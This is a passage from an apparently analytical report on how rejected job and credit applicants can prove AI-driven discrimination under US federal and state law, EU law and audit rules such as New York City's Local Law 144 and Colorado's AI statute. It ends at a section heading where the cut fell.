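Proving that the employer knew about the bias may not be enough either. In *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court upheld a state law that gave military veterans priority for government jobs, although nearly all veterans were men. Legislators knew how the law would affect women, but the Court required proof that they chose it at least partly because of that effect. *Feeney* concerned the Constitution, not Title VII, but under the same standard, an employer that reads a study showing bias and keeps the model because it is cheap would not have intended to discriminate.

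Claimants can prove intent indirectly. Courts may consider the size of a disparity together with other signs, such as a sudden departure from the usual procedure. With a general-purpose model, the most useful evidence is probably the prompt's revision history. If an employer rewrote its prompt three times and stopped when the shortlist contained fewer women, a court might infer intent. An employer that never checked the shortlist's make-up would face less legal risk, so an intent rule gives companies a reason not to test for disparities.

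A claimant might also argue that a model whose output depends on her name treats her differently because of race, even if nobody intended it, and that the employer is as responsible for its software as it would be for a recruiter. This is a reasonable reading of "because of", but in *Mobley v. Workday* the judge rejected the claim of intentional discrimination, and the case is proceeding on the claim of discriminatory effects.

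### The US federal retreat from the effects test

President Trump's executive order of 23 April 2025, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (2025), made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible and told agencies to give its enforcement low priority. Crowell & Moring's *President Trump Issues Executive Order Deprioritizing Disparate Impact Theory of Discrimination* (2025) quotes the order's main reason, that this liability "all but requires" businesses to consider race and engage in "racial balancing" to avoid lawsuits.

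The EEOC followed on 15 September with a directive that told investigators to close all pending disparate-impact charges, according to Hontos, Sullivan and Gillespie (2025) in *Justice Department Eliminates Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VI*. Crowell & Moring, in *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability*, describes the plan slightly more narrowly, as covering almost all charges based solely on disparate impact, and expects the agency to issue right-to-sue letters immediately instead of investigating. An applicant has to file a charge before she can sue under Title VII, and the letter lets her go to court. But she loses a free investigation by an agency that can subpoena the employer's records. If she has only a rejection email, she may be unable to write a complaint that survives a motion to dismiss.

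In December 2025, the Justice Department removed the effects test from its regulations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which forbids discrimination based on race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal money. The Department of Transportation made the same change in June 2026, and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) followed on 24 July, with immediate effect and without public consultation. According to LeadingAge (2026), an association of care providers for older people, HHS argued that the effects test raises constitutional concerns, fits poorly with the statute and makes compliance confusing and expensive.

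These changes matter because the Supreme Court held in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that individuals cannot sue over effects under Title VI, which left only the agencies to enforce that part of the rules. If a hospital that receives federal money uses a model that gives Black patients lower priority without anyone intending it, a patient has no effects claim under Title VI and the department will not bring one for her. The statistics still have some value because, as Hontos and colleagues point out, the Justice Department still accepts unequal outcomes as a possible sign of intentional discrimination.

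For decades, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) regulation on lending under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act recognised an effects test. A new version, in effect since 21 July 2026, states that the Act contains no such test. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) sets out the agency's reasons. The CFPB reads the Act's ban on discrimination "on the basis of" race and other characteristics as referring to reasons, not effects. It thinks earlier regulators relied too much on what members of Congress had said while drafting the law. It also fears that an effects test would lead lenders to balance their decisions by race.

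The new rule still prohibits using a neutral criterion that stands in for a protected characteristic if someone designed or applied it "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" people. This would cover a lender that picked postcodes to avoid Black borrowers, but rarely a general-purpose model, which can infer a borrower's background from many small clues that nobody selected. Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* (2026) reports objections from consumer advocates and Democratic lawmakers that claims will become much harder to bring as lenders rely more on AI.

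The rule also narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying for credit. The ban now covers only words and images, whereas the CFPB's official commentary used to extend it to practices such as where a lender advertised. If an AI system never shows a woman a loan advertisement, she receives no words or images for the ban to cover, so the rule removes some protection from the people least likely to notice discrimination.

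| Law | What the federal government changed | Can a private person still sue over effects? |
|---|---|---|
| Title VII (employment) | The EEOC closed charges in 2025; a Justice Department opinion in 2026 narrowed the test | Yes, after filing a charge |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | New CFPB rule, July 2026 | Unsettled; courts need not accept the CFPB's reading |
| Title VI (federally funded programmes) | Several departments removed the test, 2025–2026 | No, and not since 2001 |
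| Fair Housing Act | The 2025 order lowered the priority of enforcement | Yes, under a 2015 Supreme Court ruling |

Twenty-one state attorneys general opposed the credit rule as "arbitrary and capricious". Greenberg Traurig advises lenders to keep monitoring their disparities, because individuals can sue under the Act and, since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), courts no longer have to defer to an agency's interpretation of a statute. A borrower would still have to persuade a judge that the words "on the basis of" cover discriminatory effects.

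### The argument over Title VII

The Office of Legal Counsel made the government's most detailed case for limiting the effects test in its June 2026 opinion for the EEOC. The Office argues that because nearly every job requirement affects some groups more than others, employers that fear lawsuits will track outcomes by race and base decisions on race, as New Haven did when it discarded its firefighters' exam results. It reasons that the Constitution, which forbids the government to discriminate by race, also forbids it to push employers into discriminating. The Office concludes that the effects test is constitutional only as a way to "smoke out" practices that probably conceal intentional discrimination.

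It then tightens each step of a Title VII case:

- The employer would need to show only that its practice is a rational or helpful way to serve a valid business purpose. Aptitude tests and background checks would be presumptively job-related, and an employer would surely argue that an AI ranking belongs with them.
- The claimant would have to plead facts showing that the particular practice caused the disparity, and later prove it.
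- She would have to identify an alternative that serves the employer equally well, counting cost and other burdens, and causes a smaller disparity.

In the example of the 200 employers, the applicant must meet the second requirement before discovery, when she has neither the prompt nor the interview figures. The third is less of an obstacle than with a purpose-built test, because a plainer prompt costs no more than the old one. But she would still have to show that the plainer prompt would select equally good employees.

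The opinion's theory also suits general-purpose models badly. If the effects test is meant to expose hidden motives, there are none to expose in the example, since group B loses its 500 interviews without anyone having a motive. An applicant may still have one route, because the Office of Legal Counsel accepts that refusing an equally effective alternative can support a strong inference of discrimination. She could send the employer a test of its model and a prompt that performs as well with a smaller gap, then rely on the employer's refusal to adopt it. But under the same opinion, a race-neutral change is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. An employer that adopted her prompt would therefore be wise to record that the old one scored equally qualified people differently.

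The Office believes the effects test can also protect majority groups. Several of the studies of language models found that the models favoured women or Black applicants, so a white man might bring a claim under the test. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* quotes a labour economist who has seen employers take more interest in how their practices affect white men in particular.

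Critics reply that the opinion cannot change the law. The National Women's Law Center's *OLC EEOC Opinion Explainer* (2026) argues that the opinion contradicts Title VII and decades of court rulings. Reed Smith's *DOJ shifts stance on disparate impact* notes that the opinion does not bind courts and that Congress wrote the effects test into the statute in 1991. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* adds that the opinion binds only the EEOC.

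The critics are right about current law, but the 1991 text offers less security than they suggest. Congress had also amended the Voting Rights Act to forbid certain discriminatory results, but in *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026) the Supreme Court read that provision to impose liability only when the circumstances strongly suggest intentional discrimination. The Office of Legal Counsel relies heavily on this ruling. The Court could read Title VII the same way, though Title VII spells out each side's burden in more detail, which leaves judges less room for interpretation. For now, a claimant can use the traditional test in court but has to collect the evidence without the EEOC's help.

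### Texas, Illinois and Connecticut

State laws have become more important as federal agencies withdraw, and they differ in what they require a claimant to prove. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, forbids developing or deploying an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. Under the Act, a disparate impact alone is not enough to show that intent. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the Act, so a rejected applicant cannot sue under it.

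The attorney general can, however, demand a description of a system's training data, inputs, outputs and known limitations, which an applicant could not get before suing. This information would help explain a disparity but would rarely prove an intent to discriminate. The Act also leaves in place Texas's general employment law, which has its own disparate-impact provision. A Texan rejected because of an AI ranking may therefore still have a disparate-impact claim against the employer under that law, though not under the Act.

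Illinois took the opposite approach. Since January 2026, its Human Rights Act has forbidden employers to use AI that "has the effect of" subjecting employees to discrimination in decisions such as recruitment, hiring and promotion. It also forbids using postcodes as a proxy for protected characteristics. The rule covers generative AI and applies even if the employer did not intend to discriminate. The text is unclear about applicants, because it refers to "employees" even though it covers recruitment. It also does not separately specify how large an effect must be or how an employer could justify one. Courts may borrow the answers from existing discrimination law, in which case an Illinois applicant would face the same statistical problems as one who sues under Title VII.

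Under Connecticut's rule, which took effect in October 2026, an employer cannot defend itself against a discrimination claim by pointing out that it used AI. A company therefore cannot argue that the software, and not the company, rejected someone. The rule does not help a claimant prove a disparity, a cause or a motive, and the employer can still argue that the ranking was fair or that it did not affect the decision. The rule is most useful when companies try to blame each other, a problem Raman and colleagues warn about.

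The three laws would treat the example of the 200 employers differently. The Texas Act would not cover them without evidence that someone meant to disadvantage group B. In Illinois, an applicant could rely on the disparity if she could measure it. In Connecticut, she would need a claim under the ordinary rules, and the employer could not defend itself by blaming the model.

The federal government may challenge state effects tests. The 2025 order directed the attorney general to examine whether federal authority overrides such laws, according to the National Association of Realtors' *Executive Order Targets Disparate Impact Liability*. A challenge would be difficult in employment cases because Title VII expressly preserves state discrimination laws unless they require or permit something that Title VII forbids. The government would have to argue that an effects test pushes employers into discriminating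 by race, which is the disputed point in the Office of Legal Counsel's opinion. Some states are resisting, with 14 attorneys general issuing joint guidance in September 2026 that called disparate-impact liability valid under both state and federal law, according to Mills (2026) in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*.

### How European courts shift the burden

European equality law keeps the effects test and makes it easier to start a case. In an example from Zuiderveen Borgesius, a bank's website automatically refuses a customer a loan. The customer cannot see whether the bank's system refuses women more often than men, and the bank may not know either. EU directives partly solve this problem by requiring the defendant to prove that there was no discrimination once the claimant establishes facts from which a court may presume it.

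The rule developed from a dispute over pay at Danfoss, a Danish manufacturer. The company added individual supplements to basic wages, and employees did not know how it calculated them. A union compared the pay of 157 workers and found that men earned 6.85% more than women on average. In *Danfoss* (1989), the EU's Court of Justice held that if a pay system totally lacks transparency, and women earn less on average across a relatively large number of employees, the employer must prove that its practice does not discriminate.

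In *Danfoss*, the union did not have to show which supplement caused the pay gap between men and women. This is nearly the opposite of *Wards Cove*, in which the cannery workers had to identify the practice responsible. Applied to an AI ranking, *Danfoss* would spare an applicant from having to show whether the model, the prompt or the cut-off caused the disparity. But the union still needed statistics, even though the pay system was secret. It had pay figures for both sexes, while a job applicant usually has no comparable information about the other applicants.

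In *Meister* (2012), Galina Meister, a Russian-born software developer in her forties, applied twice for essentially the same job at a German company. It rejected her both times and would not tell her whether it had hired anyone or, if so, on what grounds. The Court of Justice held that a rejected applicant has no right to this information under the equality directives. But if an employer refuses all access to information, a court may count the refusal among the facts that create a presumption of discrimination. Other facts in Meister's favour included that the company did not dispute her qualifications and did not invite her to an interview either time.

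An applicant could use *Meister* by asking an employer for her score, the prompt and the interview rates for each group. A complete refusal would help her, but a vague answer might be enough to protect the employer, since the ruling is about refusing any access at all. National courts must also consider all the circumstances, so it is hard to predict how much a refusal would strengthen her case.

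Such a presumption arose from the use of AI in a Dutch case. Robin Pocornie, a Black student, took exams at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam during the pandemic using Proctorio, a monitoring program that checks that a student's face is visible. She said that it often failed to detect her face and that she had to shine a lamp on herself throughout her exams. She complained to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, an equality body whose opinions are not binding. In December 2022, the Institute found that her experience, together with research showing that face detection often works less well on darker skin, was enough for a presumption of indirect discrimination. It gave the university a chance to rebut the presumption.

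The university then supplied an analysis of the exam records. In October 2023, the Institute accepted that she had no more trouble logging in than other students and that her problems could have had other causes, such as her internet connection. The university had therefore rebutted the presumption, though the Institute criticised it for handling her complaint carelessly.

Pocornie lost her claim about the software, but the presumption made the university produce records that she could not have obtained alone. She did not need the program's code or its error rate for each group to get this disclosure. The records were imperfect evidence because she used a lamp, which could have made her log-in times look normal even if the program worked badly for her.

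A job applicant could try the same combination of personal experience and published research. Her experience would be less informative, because she would see only a rejection, whereas a student can see that a program has not found her face. The research on language models is also less consistent. A study showing that the employer's own model version disadvantages her group on a similar task might be enough, but a study of a 2023 model probably would not. The employer would win if its records showed that the ranking treated equally qualified applicants alike. If it had deleted those records, the shifted burden would make the employer bear the consequences of the missing evidence, whereas under Title VII the applicant normally would.

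### The AI Liability Directive and the law that replaced it

The equality directives work best against the employer or service provider that made a decision. In September 2022, the European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive, partly to help people sue the other companies involved. Under the proposal, a court could order a company to disclose evidence about a high-risk AI system if this was necessary and proportionate to the claim. If the company disobeyed, the court could presume that it had breached the relevant duty of care.

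The second device was a presumption of causation. It had three conditions:

1. The company was at fault, for instance because it broke a rule in the AI Act, and the claimant proved this or the court presumed it.
2. It was reasonably likely that the fault influenced the system's output.
3. The claimant proved that the output caused her harm.

The court would then presume that the fault caused the output, unless the company proved otherwise. Suppose a recruitment-software company failed to check its training data for bias. An applicant who proved that failure, and proved that she lost an interview because of a low score, would not have to show how the unchecked data lowered her score. For systems that were not high-risk, the presumption would apply only if the court considered the link between the fault and the output excessively difficult to prove.

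Ziosi and colleagues argued that this moved the difficulty from proving fault to obtaining and understanding the evidence. To prove fault, a claimant might have to show that a system's data failed the AI Act's quality criteria or that its design did not allow effective human oversight. Few people could judge either from technical documents, even if a court ordered the company to hand them over. National law would also have continued to define fault and damage, so the same applicant might have won in one country and lost in another.

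The third condition was at least as serious a problem for hiring. The proposal's preamble excluded harm from human decisions that an AI system had only advised on, on the ground that such harm is no harder to trace than usual. The experiment by Wilson, Sim and colleagues suggests otherwise, since people closely followed biased recommendations while making the final choice themselves. If an employer had a recruiter make the final decision, the whole claim might have fallen outside the directive.

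In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement between the EU's legislators. It left open whether it would propose something else. The equality directives still shift the burden of proof, so the withdrawal was mainly a loss for people with claims against software companies and providers.

The revised Product Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed alongside the proposal it later withdrew, became law. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. Software, including AI, counts as a product, and the manufacturer is liable for a defect even if it was not at fault. The directive's rules on disclosure and presumed causation are much like those in the withdrawn proposal.

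But it compensates people only for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data. Under its preamble, discrimination and purely financial loss do not trigger liability by themselves, so a rejected applicant cannot use it to recover lost wages. In principle, she might claim for diagnosed depression, but she would have to show that the biased ranking was a product defect and caused her illness. The EU has therefore dropped the procedural help for most people whom AI puts at a disadvantage, though it remains available to those whom AI physically injures.

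### A claim that needs no disparity

Some US job applicants have tried to bring claims that don't require them to prove discrimination. In January 2026, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik sued Eightfold, a recruitment-software company, in a California court. Their complaint in *Kistler et al. v. Eightfold AI Inc* alleges that the company gathers information about applicants from social media and other sources, runs it through its own language model, and scores them from 0 to 5 on their "likelihood of success". It also alleges that employers then typically look only at people with high scores.

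The claimants argue that these scores are consumer reports under the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970. The Act defines a consumer report as any communication by a consumer reporting agency that a company expects to use in judging someone's eligibility for credit, insurance or a job. It can be about the person's character, reputation, personal characteristics or way of life, among other things. A consumer reporting agency is a company that is paid to regularly assemble or evaluate such information for others. If Eightfold is such an agency, applicants have rights to notice and to dispute errors, and the claimants say Eightfold respected neither right. They also rely on a similar California law.

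The applicants do not have to show that Eightfold's model disadvantages anyone. Each claim depends on whether Eightfold followed the required steps, which is easier to prove for a whole class than a disparity that may vary between employers. The National Law Review gives the damages as $100 to $1,000 for each wilful violation. In the example of the 200 employers, group B's lost interviews were worth $2.5 million in total. One wilful violation for each of the 40,000 applications would bring damages of $4 million to $40 million, and members of group A could claim as well.

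Eightfold denies the allegations and says it uses data that candidates shared intentionally or that its customers provided. In April 2026 it asked the court to dismiss the case. According to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026), it argues that it supplies software for employers' internal use and is not a consumer reporting agency. This defence is serious if the software only analyses what an applicant sent to that employer, but much weaker if Eightfold adds information from elsewhere. The case may therefore depend on what data went into the scores.

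The claimants also cite 2024 guidance from the CFPB, which suggested that a company could count as an agency if it used data from other employers or public sources to produce scores. The CFPB withdrew that guidance in May 2025. The withdrawal does not change the statute, but it may make wilfulness harder to prove. In *Safeco v. Burr* (2007), the Supreme Court held that a company does not wilfully violate the Act if it follows a reasonable reading of an unclear provision, even a mistaken one.

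Akin's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) reports that the case moved to federal court and was still at the pleading stage in late April. On 1 October, Mills still described the main legal question as open. The move matters because federal courts require a claimant to have suffered a concrete injury, and a missing notice may not be one. *California Courts of Appeal Split on Standing Requirement* (Fliegel and Simons, 2026) describes a ruling that claimants under the Act need no such injury in California's state courts, but the state's appeal courts disagree about this. If the federal judge finds no concrete injury, the case could return to state court.

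The theory would be harder to use against the provider of a general-purpose model. If an employer sends the model a résumé and a prompt, the score it receives may be based on no other information about the applicant. The provider trained the model on public text, some of which describes real people, but did not collect that text to report on job applicants and may not know that anyone is using the model for hiring. A company that builds recruitment software on the model and adds data from social media would be a more likely target.

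If the theory succeeds, it could indirectly help with discrimination claims. Under the Act, an employer that intends to reject an applicant because of a consumer report must first give her a copy. An applicant who received her score before the rejection would know that software had assessed her, though not how anyone else had scored. She could then ask for the records before they were routinely deleted.

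## Duties that apply before any harm is proved

A discrimination lawsuit begins with someone who suspects that an employer wronged her, however the law divides the burden of proof. Legislators can also require employers to test their software, tell applicants about it and keep records, even if nobody has complained. These duties cost money even where there is no discrimination, so the case for them depends on how poorly lawsuits work on their own.

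### Lawsuits or rules

Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, an economic analysis of accident law, lists four considerations for choosing between liability after harm and rules before it: whether the authorities or the private parties know more about the risk, whether a wrongdoer could pay for all the harm, how likely the wrongdoer is to escape a lawsuit, and administrative cost. An unintended disparity from a shared model resembles an accident closely enough for the comparison to be useful.

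In the example of the 200 employers, each employer knows its own vacancy, prompt and cut-off better than a regulator could. This favours liability, which leaves each employer to work out how to avoid harm. But an employer probably doesn't know that there is a disparity, because its own figures have only about a 15% chance of revealing one. A regulator with all 200 sets of figures would almost certainly see it.

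Most employers could also pay for the harm they cause, which favours liability over rules. Group B loses about 2.5 interviews per employer, worth $12,500 at the earlier estimate of $5,000 each. The case for rules is stronger when a company could cause more harm than it could pay for. A small software supplier, for example, might be unable to pay if it owed all $2.5 million.

The chance of escaping a lawsuit is a strong reason for duties that apply before harm is proved. Suppose an employer's prompt could cause $12,500 of harm, and there is a 2% chance that someone sues the employer and wins that amount. The employer's expected cost is 0.02 × $12,500 = $250. If a proper test of the prompt costs $3,000, an employer that considers only money will not run the test, even though it could prevent $12,500 of harm. Damages 50 times as high would restore the incentive, but Title VII doesn't allow punitive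 damages for disparate impact.

Shavell (2012) shows in a simplified model that negligence law has a built-in advantage over regulation in administrative cost. A court examines a company's conduct only after harm occurs, whereas a regulator also has to check companies that never harm anyone. If an audit costs $20,000, auditing all 200 employers costs $4 million, more than group B loses in one round of hiring. An annual audit that covers several rounds would be easier to justify. The advantage of liability also depends on people noticing the harm, and applicants who lose an interview to a biased ranking usually don't, unlike the victims of a car crash.

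Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984) concludes that using liability and regulation together is generally best, because regulators know too little about risks and companies may escape lawsuits. Discrimination adds another reason to combine them, because regulatory duties can produce the evidence needed for a lawsuit. The main duties differ considerably in how well they produce this evidence.

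| Duty | Evidence it creates | Who normally sees it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment | The company's account of the risks it foresaw and its response | The company, and a regulator that asks | The company writes it vaguely, or changes the prompt afterwards |
| Independent audit | Selection rates by group | The public, if the law requires publication | The company decides that the law does not cover it, or the data come from elsewhere |
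| Notice and explanation | The use of AI and its role in one decision | The applicant | She cannot compare her treatment with other people's |
| Record-keeping | Model versions, inputs and outputs | Nobody, until a regulator or court asks | The law leaves out the prompt, or the retention period is too short |

An impact assessment is useful mainly as evidence of what a company knew and when. If an employer wrote that its system for ranking applicants might disadvantage older people and then did nothing, the document would help a claimant. The employer's lawyers may therefore prefer general language. If the system uses a general-purpose model, the assessment can also go out of date within hours, because a recruiter can rewrite the prompt without telling the person who wrote the assessment.

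### Audits in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, was the first law to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. An employer that uses a covered tool must have it independently audited every year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The auditor reports an "impact ratio" for each group, which is the group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. The law covers race and sex but not age or disability. It sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply.

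In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students search for these documents in autumn 2023 as job seekers would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. Among 391 employers, the students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York, only 14 had posted an audit. The sample consisted mainly of companies that hire Cornell graduates, so the results are weak evidence about warehouses or restaurants.

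These figures do not show how many employers broke the law, because it covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. A tool meets this definition if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use the same model and only one would need an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether its use meets the definition, so an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer needed one. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their follow-up questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

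A longer search found more audits, but still few. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, searched for hundreds of hours and had found 44 reports, containing 116 audits, by November 2024. The audits covered about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. Employers often posted a new audit at the same web address as the old one, so the earlier results disappeared unless someone had saved them.

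Employers have a financial reason not to publish their audits. The penalty is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, or at most $547,500 a year for one continuing violation, and a discrimination lawsuit can cost much more. In a companion study, auditors said that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it, and that many, if not most, of the tools on the market violate the four-fifths rule. Yet only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8, the rule's threshold. Selective publication would produce this pattern, but Wright and colleagues could not prove that it was the cause.

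Gerchick and colleagues, in contrast, found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of audits. The two results are closer than they look, because an audit contains many ratios, about 30 per report in the earlier study. If 2.3% of ratios are below 0.8 and these are spread randomly across reports, about half of reports that size will contain at least one.

### What the published audits leave out

A low ratio in one of these audits may not describe the employer that posted it, because the law lets auditors combine data from several employers that use the same tool. An audit on a hospital's website, for example, might be mostly about airline staff. Combining data makes a gap easier to detect, but simply adding the numbers together can mislead. Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit, and they could not identify the job in 62%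 of audits.

If there is too little historical data, an auditor may use test data instead, as happened in 16% of reports. Some of these audits used randomly generated scores, which provide no information about the tool. Cen and Alur (2024) explain in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that such variation is possible because the city's rules largely let auditors decide how to access the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

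The prescribed measure can also miss a disparity. If a tool gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Suppose 50 of 100 applicants from group A and 50 of 100 from group B score above it, so the impact ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the 35 highest scorers, 20 from group A and 15 from group B, the ratio for interviews is 0.75. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, criticise the measure for this kind of error and show that it can also occur with real recruitment data. They worked for Holistic AI, which sells such audits, so they had no obvious interest in discrediting auditing.

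Missing data are a larger problem. In 83% of audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and several audits had more unknown applicants than known ones. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far this could change the results. If a tool selected s of a group's n known applicants, and the group of another x applicants is unknown, the group's true selection rate lies between

s / (n + x) and (s + x) / (n + x)

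The lower limit assumes that all the unknown applicants belonged to this group and that the tool rejected them. The upper limit assumes that they all belonged to this group and that the tool selected them. Suppose a tool selects 20 of 100 applicants from group A and 17 of 100 from group B, a ratio of 0.85, and the audit leaves out 50 applicants. Group B's true rate could be anywhere from 11% (17/150) to 45% (67/150), so the ratio could be as low as 0.57 or as high as 2.2.

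In the audits that disclosed the number of unknown applicants, 70% of the ratios had a lower limit below 0.8. That limit assumes that the unknown applicants all belong to one group, which Gerchick and colleagues accept is unlikely. When they assumed that these applicants had the same make-up as the rest, the share of ratios below 0.8 fell to 28%. The published ratios are therefore not good evidence that the tools pass the four-fifths rule, but the calculations do not show that the tools fail it.

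City officials have done little to correct these problems. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes a December 2025 review in which the New York State Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective". The state's auditors called the city's hotline about hiring software, and 75% of their test calls never reached the responsible agency. That agency had found one problem in 32 published audits, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same 32. The agency has agreed to carry out most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including demonstrations of the tools where appropriate and better handling of complaints.

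Relying on complaints also brings back the difficulty the law was supposed to avoid, because an applicant who finds no notice has no particular reason to suspect a violation. An agency would depend less on applicants' suspicions if it collected every audit and required employers to explain any exemption they claim. Even then, an annual audit would describe only the prompt and model version in use at the time.

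### Colorado's repealed duty of care

Colorado's more ambitious 2024 AI law required developers and deployers of systems for important decisions, such as hiring and lending, to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. According to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), by the privacy organisation EPIC, deployers also had to run risk-management programmes and carry out impact assessments, and the law required reports to the state's attorney general. An employer that learned of a five-point gap and ignored it might have broken this law even if no applicant ever found out.

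The law never took effect. After delays, it was due to start on 30 June 2026, but Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued on 9 April to block it. The Justice Department (2026) moved to join the suit on xAI's side two weeks later. Colorado's attorney general agreed to delay enforcement, and on 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement. Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) repealed and rewrote the whole part of the state code that contained the duty of care. The new text has no such duty and does not require impact assessments or risk-management programmes. Some secondary sources wrongly say that the duty of care survived.

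The Justice Department argued that the 2024 law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection because it required companies to prevent unintentional disparate impact, and because it exempted discrimination meant to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. The first argument is much like the Office of Legal Counsel's case against the effects test in Title VII. One reply is that companies can take reasonable care without treating anyone differently by race. For example, an employer can replace a vague prompt with the same list of job requirements for every applicant. The second argument is harder to answer because the exemption let companies favour some groups deliberately, though legislators could have deleted the exemption and kept the duty.

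xAI also argued that an AI model is a form of expression, according to LexisNexis' *Trump Administration’s Challenge to CO’s AI Law & More* (2026), and that the law therefore violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. This argument is weakest against an employer. A rejection is a decision about a person, and a ban on discriminatory hiring applies to it whether a recruiter or a model wrote the reasons. It has more force for a developer that would have to change what its model says to the public. The court has not decided between these views, and EPIC suggests that the repeal may have made some or all of xAI's claims moot.

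The objections about cost probably mattered more to Colorado's legislators. When Polis signed the 2024 law, he warned that it created a "complex compliance regime". *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026), by Proskauer, a firm that advises employers, called the law's requirements "onerous". A fixed cost is hardest on small employers, whose data are also the least informative. But one software supplier could do much of the work for hundreds of customers, which would make the cost per employer small.

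### What the new Colorado law tells an applicant

From 1 January 2027, a Colorado employer must give notice before it uses software that "materially influences" a hiring decision. A link near the application form is enough. Within 30 days of rejecting an applicant, the employer must describe in plain language what part the software played and explain how the applicant can get more information and exercise their rights. Applicants who ask can also learn the software's name, developer and version number, and the types and sources of personal data it used, as far as the developer has passed these details on.

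The version number could be the most useful item, because an applicant who knows which model assessed her can look for published tests of it, or have an expert run a matched-input test before the provider retires it. But the law does not expressly entitle her to the prompt, and the employer may withhold trade secrets if it tells her that it is doing so. The description of the software's role may also be incomplete if the employer bases it on the model's own explanations, which can leave out race and gender.

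California's new privacy rules, which start on the same day, give an applicant different information. She can ask for the specific output, such as her score, and how the business used it, according to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026). However, the rules apply only if the software makes the decision without human involvement, so they don't cover a decision in which a recruiter understands the output, considers the other relevant information and has the authority to change the result. They also exclude most small businesses, whereas Colorado's law has no such exemption. Neither state gives her the other applicants' scores, so she still couldn't show a disparity.

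A rejected applicant in Colorado can also ask for a human review, but the employer has to offer one only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have the authority to change the decision, must consider the available evidence and must not simply accept the software's output. These conditions are sensible, given how readily people follow biased advice, but an outsider can hardly check whether the reviewer simply accepted the output. The review would be more convincing if the reviewer could not see the original score.

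The cost of reviews should be manageable. If all 165 people rejected by one employer in the example asked for a review, and each review took 20 minutes, the reviews would take 55 hours. At $50 an hour, they would cost $2,750, compared with a loss of $12,500 to group B. In practice, far fewer people would ask. But reviews that repeat the original decisions would prevent none of the loss.

The Colorado law does not cover tools that only summarise or organise information for a person to review, so an employer could stay outside it by asking a model to summarise résumés instead of ranking them. A summary that leaves out a woman's management experience could keep her from getting an interview, just as a low score could. The law also excludes advertising, so people who never see a job advertisement get no notice.

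A chatbot can be exempt if its terms of use prohibit using it to make important decisions about people and nobody has marketed, configured or "intended" it for that purpose. An employer that pastes résumés into such a chatbot and asks for a ranking arguably intends that use, so it probably could not rely on the exemption. A court or regulator would have to confirm this reading.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) explains that only the attorney general can enforce the new law, so applicants cannot sue under it, and that until 2030 companies generally get 60 days to fix a correctable violation. An employer that sent no explanations might fix this by sending them late. If an applicant sues under the state's ordinary discrimination law instead, the new law divides liability between the developer and the deployer according to their relative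 fault. Her lawyer may then have to establish how much of the disparity came from the model and how much from the prompt, a question that may have no single correct answer.

Even the attorney general may be unable to act at first. In April 2026, a federal court ordered the attorney general's office not to pursue violations that occur before the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction, or within 14 days after the ruling. The order also covers the replacement law. In October, Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that enforcement was still suspended.

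The detailed rules are also still in dispute. The attorney general's draft would take effect on 1 January 2027, and his department says it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. Writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objects in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that this promise is not binding and that the department has published no cost estimate. He asks for at least 12 months after the final rules, or for staged deadlines. Consumer groups, including EPIC, want stronger rules. The request for a cost estimate is reasonable, but the Chamber's argument would be stronger if it provided its own.

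### Keeping the records

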